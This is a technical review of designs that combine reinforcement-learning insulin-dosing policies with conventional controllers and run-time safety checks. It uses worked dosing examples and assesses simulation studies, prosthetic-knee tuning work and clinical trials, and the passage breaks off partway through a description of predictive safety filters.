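A hypothetical insulin device has only two permitted settings, for someone who eats three meals a day with 60 grams of carbohydrate each. Setting A gives a background rate of 0.5 units an hour and 8 units per meal. Setting B gives 1 unit an hour and 4 units per meal. Each delivers 36 units a day, and each kept this person's glucose in range when tested alone. If the tuner uses A at mealtimes and B in between, the person gets the larger meal doses and the larger background rate, for a total of 48 units a day. In the four hours after lunch, that is 2 units more than A alone would deliver, enough to lower glucose by a further 100 mg/dL if each unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. The separate tests did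 not cover this combination, because no one tested B on a patient who had just received A's meal dose.

One way to repair the argument is to find a single set S of safe states, like the recoverable region, that works for every setting. If s is in S, then f(s, κ(s; θ)) must also be in S for every permitted θ. With such a set, called a common certificate, safety does not depend on how fast θ is tuned. The requirement is demanding because the same S must work for both the most aggressive and the most conservative settings.

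The alternative is to change settings slowly. Suppose that under any fixed setting the patient settles into a regular pattern, and that the distance from the pattern shrinks by a factor ρ at each step. The tuner changes the settings every N steps, by at most Δ, which moves the pattern by at most LΔ. The right measure of distance may also differ between settings, and switching measures can inflate the distance by a factor μ. After many changes, the distance from the current pattern is at most

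LΔ / (1 − μρᴺ), provided that μρᴺ is less than 1

If one measure works for all settings, μ is 1 and the bound holds for any N. Otherwise the tuner has to wait long enough between changes for μρᴺ to fall below 1. One published estimate puts the memory at about 40 minutes, which makes ρ about 0.88 per five-minute step. A tuner that acts at every step then has a bound only if μ is below 1.13, and even with μ at 1 the distance can reach 8.5 times LΔ. A daily tuner has N = 288, which makes ρᴺ nearly zero, so the distance stays close to LΔ unless μ is extremely large. Tuning too fast can also make a loop unstable even when each setting is stable on its own. The bound limits how far the patient strays from a tested pattern, so the pattern itself must stay above 70 mg/dL by at least that margin.

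*Precise Insulin Delivery for Artificial Pancreas* (Mameche, Abedou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuzzy insulin controller with nine rules. Each rule computes a dose as a × error + b × rate of change + c, and the controller blends the nine results, so there are 27 numbers to set. An RL policy resets all 27 at every time step instead of adjusting them in a slower loop. The system is in effect a learned dosing policy in the form of a conventional controller, because the RL policy could set every a and b to zero and every c to the same dose, and the controller would deliver that dose. Only tight limits on the 27 numbers could prevent this, and the paper describes none.

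Mameche and colleagues note that the stability of a fixed fuzzy controller can be analyzed, whereas an RL policy is a black box. They claim that the combination has the stability and safety of the fuzzy part. But an analysis of fixed parameters does not apply to parameters that change at every step, and they present no stability analysis of the adaptive version. Their evidence consists of plots from a standard mathematical model of type 1 diabetes. After a very large meal, glucose fell below the 90 mg/dL target with the fixed controller but not with the adaptive one, which also kept the peak lower. The reported average insulin dose of 0.60 to 0.65 units per second would be more than 50,000 units a day, so the unit of measurement is presumably wrong.

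### What a contraction argument assumes

*Data-Driven Personalization of Automated Insulin Delivery* (Kashani, Tavasoli and Shakeri, 2026) makes the most careful argument for slow tuning. Its method is projected gradient descent rather than standard RL. Each day the program estimates how changing two settings of an MPC-based controller would affect a daily risk score, then moves both settings a step in the direction that should lower the score, within their permitted range. It does not learn a value function or a rule that maps patient states to actions. It raises the same safety question as an RL tuner, though, because it also adjusts a conventional controller's settings in a slow outer loop.

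One setting scales the background insulin, and the other controls how strongly the MPC limits further insulin while earlier doses are still acting.

The proof rests on contraction. Take two copies of a patient who start in different states but then receive the same meals and the same sequence of settings. Contraction means that the distance between them shrinks exponentially:

d(t) ≤ e^(−λt) d(0)

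Kashani and colleagues assume this, with one measure of distance for every permitted setting and every sequence of settings. They therefore assume the common stability certificate (μ = 1 in the notation above), which is the hard part to establish.

Kashani and colleagues support the assumption mainly with evidence about the body without a controller. In type 1 diabetes, insulin affects glucose, but glucose does not affect insulin, because the pancreas no longer responds. Each half of the system contracts, meaning that the effect of its starting point fades. In one simple model this happens on a timescale of about 40 minutes, so transients are gone in four to six hours. A controller restores the missing link by dosing insulin according to glucose, but it does so with a delay, and delayed feedback can make control loops oscillate. Kashani and colleagues call it plausible that the whole loop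 still contracts, since the controllers are designed to be stabilising. That seems reasonable for a well-tuned controller, but it is not a proof, and the purpose of a tuner is to move the controller away from the tuning that people have tested.

The main theorem also assumes that meals and other disturbances repeat identically every day, that the risk score has a single well-behaved minimum, and that the program knows the exact slope. Under these assumptions, the settings converge to the best values if the step size is below a stated limit. A second result allows noise and changing days, but guarantees only that the settings end up near the best values, for a "sufficiently small" step. The simulations use a step size of 1, and the paper does not give values for the constants needed to check whether this is small enough. Contraction also does not limit how low glucose can go along the way,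 and the paper notes that meals and exercise can still cause large swings.

In simulation the method did modest good and no visible harm. These are the results for 100 virtual adults in week 17, with meals and insulin sensitivity that varied:

| Tuning in Kashani and colleagues | In range | Above 180 | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 31.0% | 1.44% |
| Overall insulin scale (an existing method) | 67.7% | 31.4% | 0.99% |
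| The two new settings | 71.2% | 27.4% | 1.45% |
| Existing method for a week, then the new settings | 70.9% | 27.8% | 1.34% |

The new tuning reduced high glucose and left lows unchanged, while the existing method reduced lows and left high glucose unchanged. When the new tuning replaced the existing method, time below range rose from 1.03% in week 4 to 1.34% in week 17. That is still slightly better than no tuning, but a four-week test would miss the increase.

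### Mistaking a disturbance for a change in the patient

A slow tuner can still misadjust the settings after a bad day, even if the patient hasn't changed. Suppose someone forgets to enter lunch on Monday and has high glucose all afternoon. The day's summary looks much as it would if insulin had become less effective, so the tuner lowers the lunch ratio. On Tuesday the person enters lunch correctly and gets too much insulin. With a 5% cap on the adjustment, glucose ends up 16 mg/dL lower than it would have with the original ratio. If the tuner could move the ratio from 10 to 8 grams per unit in one step, a 60-gram lunch would get 7.5 units instead of 6, and glucose would end up 75 mg/dL lower.

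Caps work less well against disturbances that last. If an infection raises a person's insulin needs by 30%, the tuner, moving in steps of 5%, lowers the ratio from 10 to 7.7 in six days, which is correct while the person is ill. If the infection then clears overnight, a 60-gram meal still gets 7.8 units instead of 6, enough to lower glucose by an extra 90 mg/dL. The ratio takes another six days to return to 10, because the cap slows correct updates as well as wrong ones. The fast loop can withhold some insulin, but in the hotel study by Buckingham and colleagues it offset only about a quarter of an oversized breakfast dose within four hours.

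Kashani and colleagues point out that their daily update behaves like the accumulated-error term in PID control and can destabilise the loop for the same reason. To avoid reacting to noise, their program gives more weight to past days when the settings were close to today's, and takes smaller steps when it has few such days. It also deliberately shifts the background scale by 0.1 in alternating directions every day, and the other setting every two days. Without this variation, the program could not separate the effect of a setting from the effect of the day. Even so, the paper's error bound multiplies the largest unexplained day-to-day change in risk by about 16. Larger deliberate shifts would reduce that factor, but would also expose the patient to larger experimental changes each day.

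### Tuning a powered knee

Researchers have gone further with people in prosthetics, where manual tuning can take hours. A powered knee commonly uses impedance control, which makes the joint behave like a spring with a damper:

torque = stiffness × (rest angle − knee angle) − damping × angular velocity

In *Online Reinforcement Learning Control for the Personalization of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wen, Brandt and colleagues used RL to tune a prosthetic knee's controller for one able-bodied person and one person with an amputation. The controller divides each stride into four phases with three settings each, and RL tuned all 12 settings. Both people walked on a treadmill at a fixed speed. The knee reached its target motion after about 300 strides on average, or 10 minutes.

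*Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2020) tested a faster method on two able-bodied men and two men with above-knee amputations. The method updates the settings every four strides. Tuning took an average of 38 updates when it started from a policy trained on earlier data, compared with 96 when it started from a random policy. Each trial began with settings that the experimenters had confirmed would let the person walk without a handrail. If the peak knee angle in any phase strayed more than 12 degrees from its target, the device returned to those settings.

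This limit was needed when one of the men with an amputation started with a policy trained on an able-bodied participant. The tuner repeatedly made the early stance phase (just after the foot lands) worse until it hit the limit and reset. The phase reached its target only after three updates to the policy itself. In another trial, Li and colleagues found that the settings for this phase never fully stabilized. They suggest that the tuner was still responding to disturbances from contact with the ground.

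Returning to earlier settings works for a robotic knee because the effects of a bad setting mostly end within a few strides, as long as the wearer has not fallen. In insulin dosing, however, going back to yesterday's carbohydrate ratio does not remove the insulin already delivered under today's ratio.

A follow-up, *Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026), applied the method to the Össur Power Knee. The policy adjusted the four settings that prosthetists already use and left the manufacturer's controller unchanged. Each update could change a setting by at most 15% of its range. The starting policy came from 150 tuning steps with one person on a treadmill. Three other non-disabled men then walked on a five-metre walkway with the knee fitted through an adapter. All four trials reached the target motion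 in 8 to 18 updates, which took 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. Only one trial lasted long enough for the policy to be retrained during it.

At that rate the tuner could take a setting across its whole range in seven updates, or 42 strides. That takes little time, but it is slow relative to how long earlier strides affect a person's gait. One participant stumbled early in both of his trials, which shifted the measured knee angle by about 7 degrees in one trial and 14 in the other. The angle recovered within one update each time, and nobody fell. Liu and colleagues do not say what caused the stumbles. Each trial began from random settings, so poor settings may have contributed. The participant was able-bodied and walked on a level floor in a safety harness, and someone with an amputation would find it much harder to recover from a stumble on a staircase.

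## Learned doses added to or averaged with the conventional command

A learned policy that only tunes settings leaves every dose to the conventional controller. Two other designs give it a direct share in the dose:

- addition: u = conventional dose + learned dose
- averaging: u = w × learned dose + (1 − w) × conventional dose, with a weight w between 0 and 1

Adding the learned dose to the conventional one can cause an overdose even when each dose is reasonable on its own. Averaging avoids this because the result always lies between the two doses, but it still delivers part of a dangerous learned dose when the conventional controller has computed a dose of zero.

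### Two correct doses added together

If a person has a glucose of 200 mg/dL, a target of 100 and a correction factor of 50, the correct dose is (200 − 100) / 50 = 2 units. Suppose the learned policy and the conventional algorithm both compute this dose. If the device adds the two doses and neither part accounts for the other's, the person gets 4 units, and the predicted glucose is 200 − 4 × 50 = 0 mg/dL. The body would offset some of the fall by releasing stored glucose, but people lose consciousness well before glucose reaches zero. A doubled correction leaves glucose as far below the target as it started above it, so the error is worst when glucose is high, which is also when a large dose looks most reasonable.

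A shared record of insulin on board prevents this if the two parts take turns. If the learned policy goes first and the device records its 2 units, the conventional controller computes (200 − 100) / 50 − 2 = 0 and adds nothing. If both parts read the record at the same moment, it shows no insulin on board and each gives 2 units. At the next reading the record correctly shows 4 units, but with a background rate of 0.8 units an hour, the pump would have to suspend delivery for two and a half hours to withhold the extra 2 units.

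The record also has to show what each dose was for. Suppose the learned policy detects a meal and gives 4 units of insulin before most of the meal's glucose has reached the sensor. A conventional controller that counts the 4 units but has no information about the meal will forecast low blood glucose and cut the background insulin, which undoes part of a correct dose.

Separate caps do not stop the double dose, because a limit of 3 units each on the learned and conventional doses lets both 2-unit doses through. A cap of 2.5 units on the sum would prevent it here, leaving the person at 75 mg/dL. But that cap would also block the 6 units that someone with a carbohydrate ratio of 10 grams per unit needs for a 60-gram meal.

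Another remedy, called residual policy learning, is to train the learned policy while the conventional controller is running. The reward then reflects the effect of the summed dose, so the policy learns to supply only what the controller leaves out. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues used it as a comparison method in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems* (2024), on two simulated glucose problems, one with insulin alone and one with insulin and glucagon. They counted how many of the first 100 training episodes failed, meaning that the patient crossed a preset safety bound.

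| Average failures in the first 100 episodes, Tian and colleagues | Insulin only | Insulin and glucagon |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 0 | 0 |
| MPC plus a learned addition | 7.8 | 5.6 |
| Learned policy alone | 19.0 | 59.4 |

Adding the learned dose to the MPC controller's command was safer than using RL alone but less safe than using MPC alone. The MPC controller had no failures by itself, but it could not always cancel what the learned policy added. The combination's failures happened while the policy was still exploring, so they do not show that adding a fully trained policy would be dangerous.

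A ventilator that doubled a pressure correction could release the excess within the same breath.

### A learned meal dose with partial accounting

*An automatic deep reinforcement learning bolus calculator for automated insulin delivery systems* (Ahmad, Beneyto and colleagues, 2024) describes a device that adds together the patient's background rate, a correction from a PD controller (PID without the accumulated-error term) and a meal bolus. A separate algorithm detects meals from the glucose trace, and the learned policy then chooses the bolus. The device estimates insulin on board from all three sources. When the estimate gets close to a preset maximum, the device raises the PD controller's glucose target so that the controller gives less insulin.

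The PD controller's safety layer counts the learned policy's boluses, but the policy takes only glucose readings as input, so it does not directly account for the insulin the PD controller delivers. A further rule adjusts the chosen bolus for insulin left from earlier boluses, but not for what the PD controller delivered while glucose was rising.

As printed, that rule also has a gap. When glucose is 180 mg/dL or more, the device subtracts a scaled amount of bolus insulin on board from the chosen dose, but only if the chosen dose is the larger of the two. Otherwise it delivers the chosen dose in full. With a scaling factor of 1 and a chosen dose of 3 units, a patient with 2.9 units on board gets 0.1 units, while a patient with 3.1 units on board gets 3 units. The error may be only in the paper, not the software. A simulation of ordinary days could easily miss it, because it matters only when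 two large boluses come close together.

Ahmad and colleagues trained 24 small neural networks for each virtual patient, one for each combination of three meals and eight ranges of starting glucose. Each network chooses among 15 doses. They simulated 14 days for 68 virtual adults but removed one patient from the analysis because training had failed. A real device would need a way to recognise such a patient before treatment began.

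| Median results in Ahmad and colleagues | In range | Below 54 | Above 250 | Lowest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced meals, standard formula with carbohydrate errors | 76.2% | 0% | 1.9% | 67 mg/dL |
| Announced meals, learned bolus | 75.7% | 0% | 1.6% | 72 mg/dL |
| Detected meals, learned bolus | 71.2% | 0.4% | 4.1% | 43 mg/dL |

When meals were announced, the learned bolus did about as well as the standard formula, even though it used no carbohydrate count. Most of the harm occurred when meals were detected automatically. The detector took 30 to 40 minutes to recognise a meal and caught about 95% of lunches and dinners, but only 58% of breakfasts and 8% of snacks.

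False detections are the greater danger for an additive device because the whole bolus is then unneeded insulin. At dinner there were about 2.4 false detections per patient over the two weeks, and the researchers counted eight episodes of low glucose linked to them. Half of the virtual patients had a lowest reading of about 43 mg/dL or less, although the researchers argue that the steep fall in glucose after meals carried no risk of severe lows because it started from a higher peak.

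### A meal detector tested in people

A related design, in which the added component learned from labelled examples instead of by RL, has more evidence from people. Mosquera-Lopez, Wilson and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling fully automated insulin delivery through meal detection and size estimation*, added a neural network to an MPC insulin controller. They trained the network on two weeks of data from 199 simulated patients. It uses the last two hours of glucose and insulin data to estimate the probability that the person has eaten and to place the meal in one of five size ranges.

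If the probability exceeds 0.86, the system recommends a bolus. It starts with the usual dose for a meal of the estimated size and takes off 1% for each minute since the meal probably began. For 30 grams of carbohydrate, a ratio of 10 grams per unit and a delay of 25 minutes, the system recommends 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 units.

Fifteen adults enrolled in a randomised crossover trial. Each was to eat the same breakfast on two visits without announcing it, once with MPC alone and once with the detector added. Two participants withdrew during the MPC-only visit, one because of high glucose and the other because of high ketones, which the researchers attributed to a ketogenic diet. The analysis covered the four hours after breakfast for the remaining 13.

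Neither primary outcome differed significantly. Time in range was 9.1 percentage points higher with the detector (95% confidence interval from 1.5 points lower to 22.9 points higher). The rise in glucose above its starting level, added up over the four hours, was slightly smaller, but the confidence interval was very wide. Time above 180 mg/dL, a secondary outcome, was 10.8 percentage points lower with the detector (p = 0.04). Four hours after the meal, median glucose was 148.5 mg/dL with the detector and 191 mg/dL without it.

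The detector mostly changed the timing of insulin delivery. People received an average of 8.7 units with the detector, compared with 7.6 without it, and they received more of the insulin early. The difference of 1.1 units is smaller than a typical meal bolus, so the MPC controller probably reduced its own delivery after the bolus, as it should in an additive device.

Time below 70 mg/dL did not differ significantly, but the trial, with 13 people and one breakfast, was too small to rule out a meaningful increase. With the detector, one participant went below 70 mg/dL after a meal bolus, and participants took carbohydrate twice for predicted lows, whereas nobody needed carbohydrate under MPC alone.

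The network detected 20 of 24 meals during the detector visit, which included breakfast and, for some participants, a second meal. Detection took 26 minutes on average. The network also raised four false alarms, one of them after a participant took carbohydrate to treat low glucose. It classified the resulting sharp rise in glucose as a meal, so the system called for insulin as the participant was recovering. The participant's risk score for low glucose stayed below the level the researchers considered high. They plan to switch off detection whenever a user reports taking rescue carbohydrate, but this depends on the user remembering to report it.

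People checked each dose before the pump delivered it, so the trial did not test a fully automatic device. Participants had to acknowledge every alert and could change the carbohydrate estimate. An investigator then reviewed the dose, considering the insulin still available, the time since the last meal and the glucose trend. Participants or investigators changed the dose after 54.5% of correct detections. The changes were small, averaging 0.35 units, and only one, of 1.5 units, was a reduction.

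The network takes recent insulin as an input, but the formula for the recommended bolus does not subtract insulin on board. The investigator therefore did part of the accounting for this insulin that an automatic device would have to do itself.

### The AIDANET trials

The University of Virginia has added an RL-trained component, which UVA (2025) calls a "Bolus Priming System with Reinforcement Learning", to AIDANET, its fully automated insulin controller. A priming dose is an early dose for a likely meal. Mosquera-Lopez and colleagues describe an earlier priming system, by Corbett and colleagues, which estimated the probability of a meal from a person's past eating patterns. It raised time in range from 52% to 57% in simulation. If such a system gives insulin for a habitual lunch that the person skips, all of that insulin is surplus.

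The trial plans to enrol 16 adults for about three weeks. They use AIDANET at home for a week, then stay at a supervised site and use each version for 18 hours, in random order. Afterwards, they go home with the RL component for a week while researchers monitor them remotely. UVA says computer simulations helped secure FDA approval for the study. This approval allows the component to be tested but not sold.

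Only the two 18-hour sessions provide a randomised comparison. If all 16 people complete them, each version will have run for a total of 288 hours (12 days). The week at home adds far more time, but it always follows the week on the standard system, so any difference might reflect practice or a change in routine.

The trial excludes anyone who has had a seizure or lost consciousness from low glucose in the past year, according to its ClinicalTrials.gov record (NCT06728059) as reproduced by the directory ClinicalTrials.Veeva. It also requires participants to have a companion who lives with them or within about 30 minutes. These precautions are sensible for an early trial, but they leave out some of the people whom an overdose would endanger most. Neither the record nor the university's announcement explains how the bolus component and AIDANET each account for the other's insulin doses.

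The record contains no results. According to Tundra Space, another trial directory, the study was still recruiting when the investigators last updated the record in May 2025, two months before the study's planned end.

A larger trial, *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* (NCT07517770), has a target of 50 participants. When its ClinicalTrials.gov record was last updated in April, the trial was not yet recruiting, and its listed start and completion dates were 1 May 2026 and 30 April 2027. According to Power's *AI Bolus Priming for Type 1 Diabetes*, one group uses a hybrid closed loop for two weeks, AIDANET for two weeks and the version with AI priming for four weeks, and the other group follows the reverse order. If everyone finishes, the AI version will have been used for 200 person-weeks, or nearly four person-years.

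Descriptions of the larger trial refer to AI that learns meal patterns but do not mention RL, so this trial may be testing a different component from the one in the first trial.

### What averaging prevents

Averaging the two doses avoids the double dose that adding them can produce. If both parts compute 2 units, any weighted average is also 2 units. The device still needs a shared record, because each part has to count the insulin delivered rather than the dose it computed. If the conventional controller computes 1 unit, the learned policy computes 3 and the pump delivers 2, a controller that logs its own dose leaves 1 delivered unit uncounted. For the person in the example, that unit causes an unexpected 50 mg/dL fall in glucose.

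In the simplified insulin model used earlier, every dose from zero up to a limit leaves the patient in a recoverable state, so the average of two acceptable doses is also acceptable. Without a check at every step that both doses are acceptable, averaging two stable controllers can produce an unstable one. If the learned dose is over the limit, the average is no longer guaranteed to be acceptable.

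In the earlier example of a person at 150 mg/dL with 2 units on board, the largest acceptable dose is 0.4 units. If the conventional controller proposes zero and the learned policy proposes 3 units, the device delivers 1.5 units with equal weights. Even if the pump then suspends for an hour, the predicted low is 150 − 3.5 × 50 + 40 = 15 mg/dL. To stay within the limit, the weight on the learned dose can be at most 0.4/3, or about 13%. If the learned policy proposed 10 units, the weight could be at most 4%.

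No fixed weight above zero is therefore safe for every dose the learned policy could propose. The designer has to limit the learned dose or reduce its weight when it is dangerous. Two studies vary the weight, one according to how well several learned policies agree and the other according to expected reward.

### Weighting by agreement

*Hybrid Control Policy for Artificial Pancreas via Ensemble Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls its design HyCPAP. It represents each proposal as a Gaussian, or bell curve, over possible doses. The centre of the curve is the proposed dose, and its spread σ (the standard deviation) stands for uncertainty. Multiplying the two curves gives another bell curve, centred on

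dose = (learned dose × σ_MPC² + MPC dose × σ_learned²) / (σ_MPC² + σ_learned²)

This is a weighted average, with weight w = σ_MPC² / (σ_MPC² + σ_learned²) on the learned dose. The learned dose gets more weight as its curve narrows. For example, MPC might propose 1.0 unit with a spread of 0.5, while the learned policies propose 3.0 units on average.

| Spread of the learned proposal | Weight on the learned dose | Combined dose |
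|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units | 10% | 1.2 units |
| 0.5 units | 50% | 2.0 units |
| 0.1 units | 96% | 2.92 units |

The learned spread comes from several policies that HyCPAP makes from one neural network by switching off different parts of it. The variance σ_learned² is the average of the policies' own variances plus the variance between their proposals. Suppose the policies' own variances are zero. If half of the policies propose 1.5 units and half propose 4.5, the spread is 1.5 and the dose stays close to the MPC dose. If half propose 2.9 and half 3.1, the spread is 0.1 and MPC has almost no effect on the dose.

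MPC produces a single dose, and the researchers chose its variance empirically rather than measuring it. When MPC proposes a dose of zero because it predicts a low, the formula therefore gives that proposal no more weight than a routine adjustment.

The formula also treats the two proposals as independent estimates of one correct dose. In the middle row of the table, the proposals are 2 units apart, four times the spread of either, but the combined curve has a spread of only 0.35 units, narrower than both. A large disagreement between MPC and the learned policies, which might be the best available warning, has no effect on the weight.

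### Does agreement show that the policies are right?

HyCPAP relies on its learned policies disagreeing when they are wrong. This is plausible for unfamiliar inputs, where training has not pushed the policies towards the same answer. It is much less plausible when the input looks familiar but the patient responds differently from the simulator. The policies share a simulator, a reward and part of a network, so they can all learn the same mistake.

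Suppose glucose is 250 mg/dL and each unit of insulin lowers the simulated patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL. The learned policies agree closely on 3.0 units, which would bring glucose to the target of 100, while MPC's dose is 1.0 unit. The combined dose is 2.92 units, for a predicted glucose of 104. But the real patient has exercised that afternoon, and each unit now lowers glucose by 100 mg/dL. The combined dose is enough to lower glucose by 292 mg/dL, which is more than the starting level. MPC's dose alone would have lowered it to 150.

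Nothing in this example makes the policies disagree. Their inputs are glucose, meal boluses, carbohydrate and insulin on board, with no measure of exercise, and the simulations did not include exercise. The spread of 0.1 shows that training gave consistent results on one simulator, but it does not show whether that simulator matches the patient. HyCPAP nevertheless gives MPC the least influence when the learned policies agree.

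The published results support the claim about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers tested HyCPAP on the ten virtual adults of the UVA/Padova simulator, with 20 runs per patient in each setting. One scenario used meals of 85 to 100 grams, which were larger than the 45 to 60 grams in the standard scenario and larger than any in the learned policies' training. When these meals were unannounced, the share of time with glucose below 70 mg/dL was 0.5% under the learned policy alone, 0.1% under MPC and zero under HyCPAP.

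The effect was larger in a version for new patients, which the researchers trained on other virtual patients and then adapted with about six days of data from the new patient. With large unannounced meals, glucose went below 39 or above 400 mg/dL in 20% of runs under the learned policy alone and in none under the combined version. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 10.3% of the time under the learned policy and 0.1% under the combined version. MPC alone did just as well as the combined version on both measures, and its time in range was only slightly lower, at 57.8% compared with 59.1%.

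Across all scenarios, with a policy trained fully for each patient, the differences were modest:

| Overall results for HyCPAP | In range | Below 70 |
|---|---|---|
| MPC alone | 79.6% | 0.2% |
| Learned policy alone | 83.5% | 0.4% |
| HyCPAP | 84.4% | 0.2% |

Time below range differs by about three minutes a day between HyCPAP and the learned policy. No run failed under any of the three methods, so these tests could not show whether the combination prevents catastrophic failures. They also could not test the premise about agreement, because the policies were trained and tested on the same simulator, and in the fully trained case on the same virtual patient. A better test would train the policies on one simulator, run them on another with different insulin responses, and check whether their disagreement rises before harm occurs.

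### Weighting by expected reward

Tian and colleagues propose a method called RL with adaptive regularisation, or RL-AR, that does test a mismatch between model and patient. In each state s, the device delivers

u = β(s) × MPC dose + (1 − β(s)) × learned dose

Here β is the weight on the conventional controller, and a small neural network sets it for each state. Before training on the patient, β is at least 0.999 in every state. If the MPC dose is 1.0 unit and the learned dose is 3.0 units, the device therefore starts by delivering at most 1.002 units.

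Training then changes β in whatever direction raises the expected reward, so β falls in states where the learned policy appears to do better than MPC. The researchers prove that once the learned policy is optimal, the best value of β is zero, and in their glucose experiment β fell to about zero. At that point the device delivers the full 3.0 units and MPC has no influence, so in RL-AR the conventional controller protects the patient only during training.

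The main safety theorem limits how far the combined device can depart from MPC:

|V_combined(s) − V_MPC(s)| ≤ K × (1 − β(s)) × Δa

V is the expected total reward from state s, Δa is the difference between the two proposed doses and K is a constant. When β is close to 1, the right-hand side is small relative to K. However, the theorem concerns expected reward, and this average can change little even when a rare catastrophe is possible. K is also proportional to the number of possible states, which the theorem assumes is finite. Glucose varies continuously, so the theorem gives no usable figure for a real device.

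Even with a usable figure, staying close to MPC protects the patient only if MPC is safe for that patient. The argument also requires β to stay high in rarely visited states until the device has enough experience with them. Tian and colleagues expect this because common states contribute most of the training data. But a neural network does not store a separate β for each state, so lowering β in common states can also lower it in rare ones.

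The experiments deliberately gave MPC an inaccurate model. In the insulin-only problem, insulin's effect faded at a rate of 0.0142 per minute in the model but 0.005 per minute in the simulated patient. RL-AR still had no failures in the first 100 training episodes of any of five runs, either in this problem or in the one with two hormones. After training, it earned more reward than either MPC or RL alone on both glucose problems.

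The "no failures" result is weaker than it sounds because Tian and colleagues do not state what glucose level counts as a failure. Their reward function applies its special penalty of 100,000 only when glucose leaves the range from 10 to 1,000 mg/dL. If the same range defines failure, a virtual patient could spend hours at 30 mg/dL without being counted as a failure.

Tian and colleagues then increased the mismatch to find where the method fails. Failures appeared when the patient's rates of insulin clearance and loss of insulin effect were both at most three-eighths of those in the MPC model. The researchers attribute all of these failures to MPC's misleading forecasts. RL-AR was about as safe as MPC alone, and a device that starts with β near 1 can't be expected to do better.

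With the largest mismatch, β fell quickly and the learned policy took over, which stopped the failures. The device learned this correction from episodes in which the virtual patient had already crossed the safety bound. Each failure ended the episode, and the next began with the patient reset to a normal state.

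## Conventional controllers and limits that override the learned policy

In RL-AR, the conventional controller loses influence as the learned policy improves. With an override check, the conventional side permanently keeps final control over each dose, because no learned dose reaches the pump without passing the check. Engineers have applied such checks to aircraft, road vehicles and spacecraft under the name run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the check two aims, which are to keep the system safe and to change the proposed action as little as safety allows.

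### Trimming a dose

Take a person with a glucose of 150 mg/dL, 1 unit of insulin on board and a correction factor of 50. The simplified model used earlier credits an hour of pump suspension with 40 mg/dL. If glucose must not fall below 70, a dose of u units is acceptable when

150 − 50 × (1 + u) + 40 ≥ 70

The largest acceptable dose is 1.4 units. If the learned policy proposes 1.5 units, the predicted low is 65 mg/dL, so the check reduces the dose to 1.4 units, which raises the predicted low to exactly 70 and leaves no margin. The pump must then immediately suspend background insulin, because the calculation assumes a full hour without it.

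A fixed dose limit is a cruder trim:

delivered dose = max(0, min(proposed dose, limit))

A fixed limit on insulin doses requires only two comparisons per reading and no model of the patient. But it doesn't account for insulin on board, the insulin still active from earlier doses, so no fixed limit above zero is safe in every recoverable state. Fixed limits are still useful against gross errors, such as a request for 25 units caused by a software fault.

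### Simplex and shields

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s. Its original purpose, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, was to let engineers test new and complex controllers on safety-critical equipment. With π for the learned policy, β for the backup controller and R for the recoverable region, the rule is:

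- if f(s, π(s)) is in R, deliver the learned dose π(s)
- otherwise, deliver the backup dose β(s)

Simplex blocks an unacceptable dose entirely instead of reducing it. In the example, it would block all 1.5 units and suspend the pump, even though 1.4 units would have been acceptable.

Checking whether a state s is in R takes little computation once engineers have a formula for R. For simple systems they can use an ellipsoid, the set of states where sᵀPs ≤ c, with the matrix P and the number c computed beforehand. Nesti and colleagues did this for a pendulum. With the 13 variables of the UVA/Padova simulator, the check would take fewer than 200 multiplications.

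Finding the region is much harder. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues explain in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that a standard calculation produces both the backup controller and the switching rule if the system and its limits are linear. They know of no direct method for nonlinear systems, which include the human body. Nesti and colleagues mention that a neural network could estimate the region, but somebody would then have to certify that network too.

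The design also handles a learned policy that crashes or responds late. It runs the neural network and the safety monitor in separate compartments of one chip, so a fault in the network cannot stop the monitor from switching control to the safe controller.

A shield does most of its computing in advance. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety as a game between the system and its environment. In an insulin device, the system would choose the doses and the environment would determine everything else, such as meals and exercise. The system loses if the patient ever enters an unsafe state.

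To solve the game, a program starts with all the safe states. It deletes any state from which no dose is certain to keep the patient inside the remaining set, and repeats this until nothing changes. The surviving set W is a simplified version of the recoverable region. If w stands for the environment's move, the shield allows these doses in state s:

allowed(s) = {a : f(s, a, w) is in W for every possible w}

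Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can come before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or come after the policy and correct only unsafe choices. If doses come in steps of 0.5 units, the person in the example could receive 0, 0.5 or 1.0 units. The shield would either offer the policy those three doses or replace a proposed dose of 1.5 units with one of them.

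At each reading, the shield only looks up a table entry, but the table can be large. Twenty bands of glucose and twenty of insulin on board make 400 states. Adding ten levels each of undigested food and recent exercise would make 40,000. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the table can leave out anything irrelevant to the safety rule, but the simplification must be conservative. If one band covers 140 to 160 mg/dL, the shield must treat a reading of 150 as 140, which lowers the largest acceptable dose from 1.4 to 1.2 units.

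### Barrier functions and predictive filters

A control barrier function h(s) measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive inside the permitted region and zero at the edge. The rule limits how much of the margin one step may use:

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state), with η between 0 and 1

The check then delivers the dose that satisfies this condition and is closest to the proposal. Let h be the predicted low minus 70. In the example, h is 70 before the dose and 70 − 50u after it. With η = 1, the check allows up to 1.4 units, as the simple trim did. With η = 0.5, it must keep at least half of the margin, so it allows up to 0.7 units. A smaller η therefore slows the patient's approach to the edge.

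The calculation takes a single line when there is one dose and one limit, but with several limits the device has to solve a small optimisation problem at each reading. Mehmood and colleagues warn that this problem may have no solution, in which case the method cannot produce a safe action.

For insulin dosing, h has to account for insulin that has not yet acted. If h were just the current glucose minus 70, the rule would hardly restrict the dose, because a dose has not started to act by the next reading.

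A predictive safety filter looks further ahead. It searches for a whole plan of N doses, using a model of the patient:

minimise (u₀ − proposed dose)²

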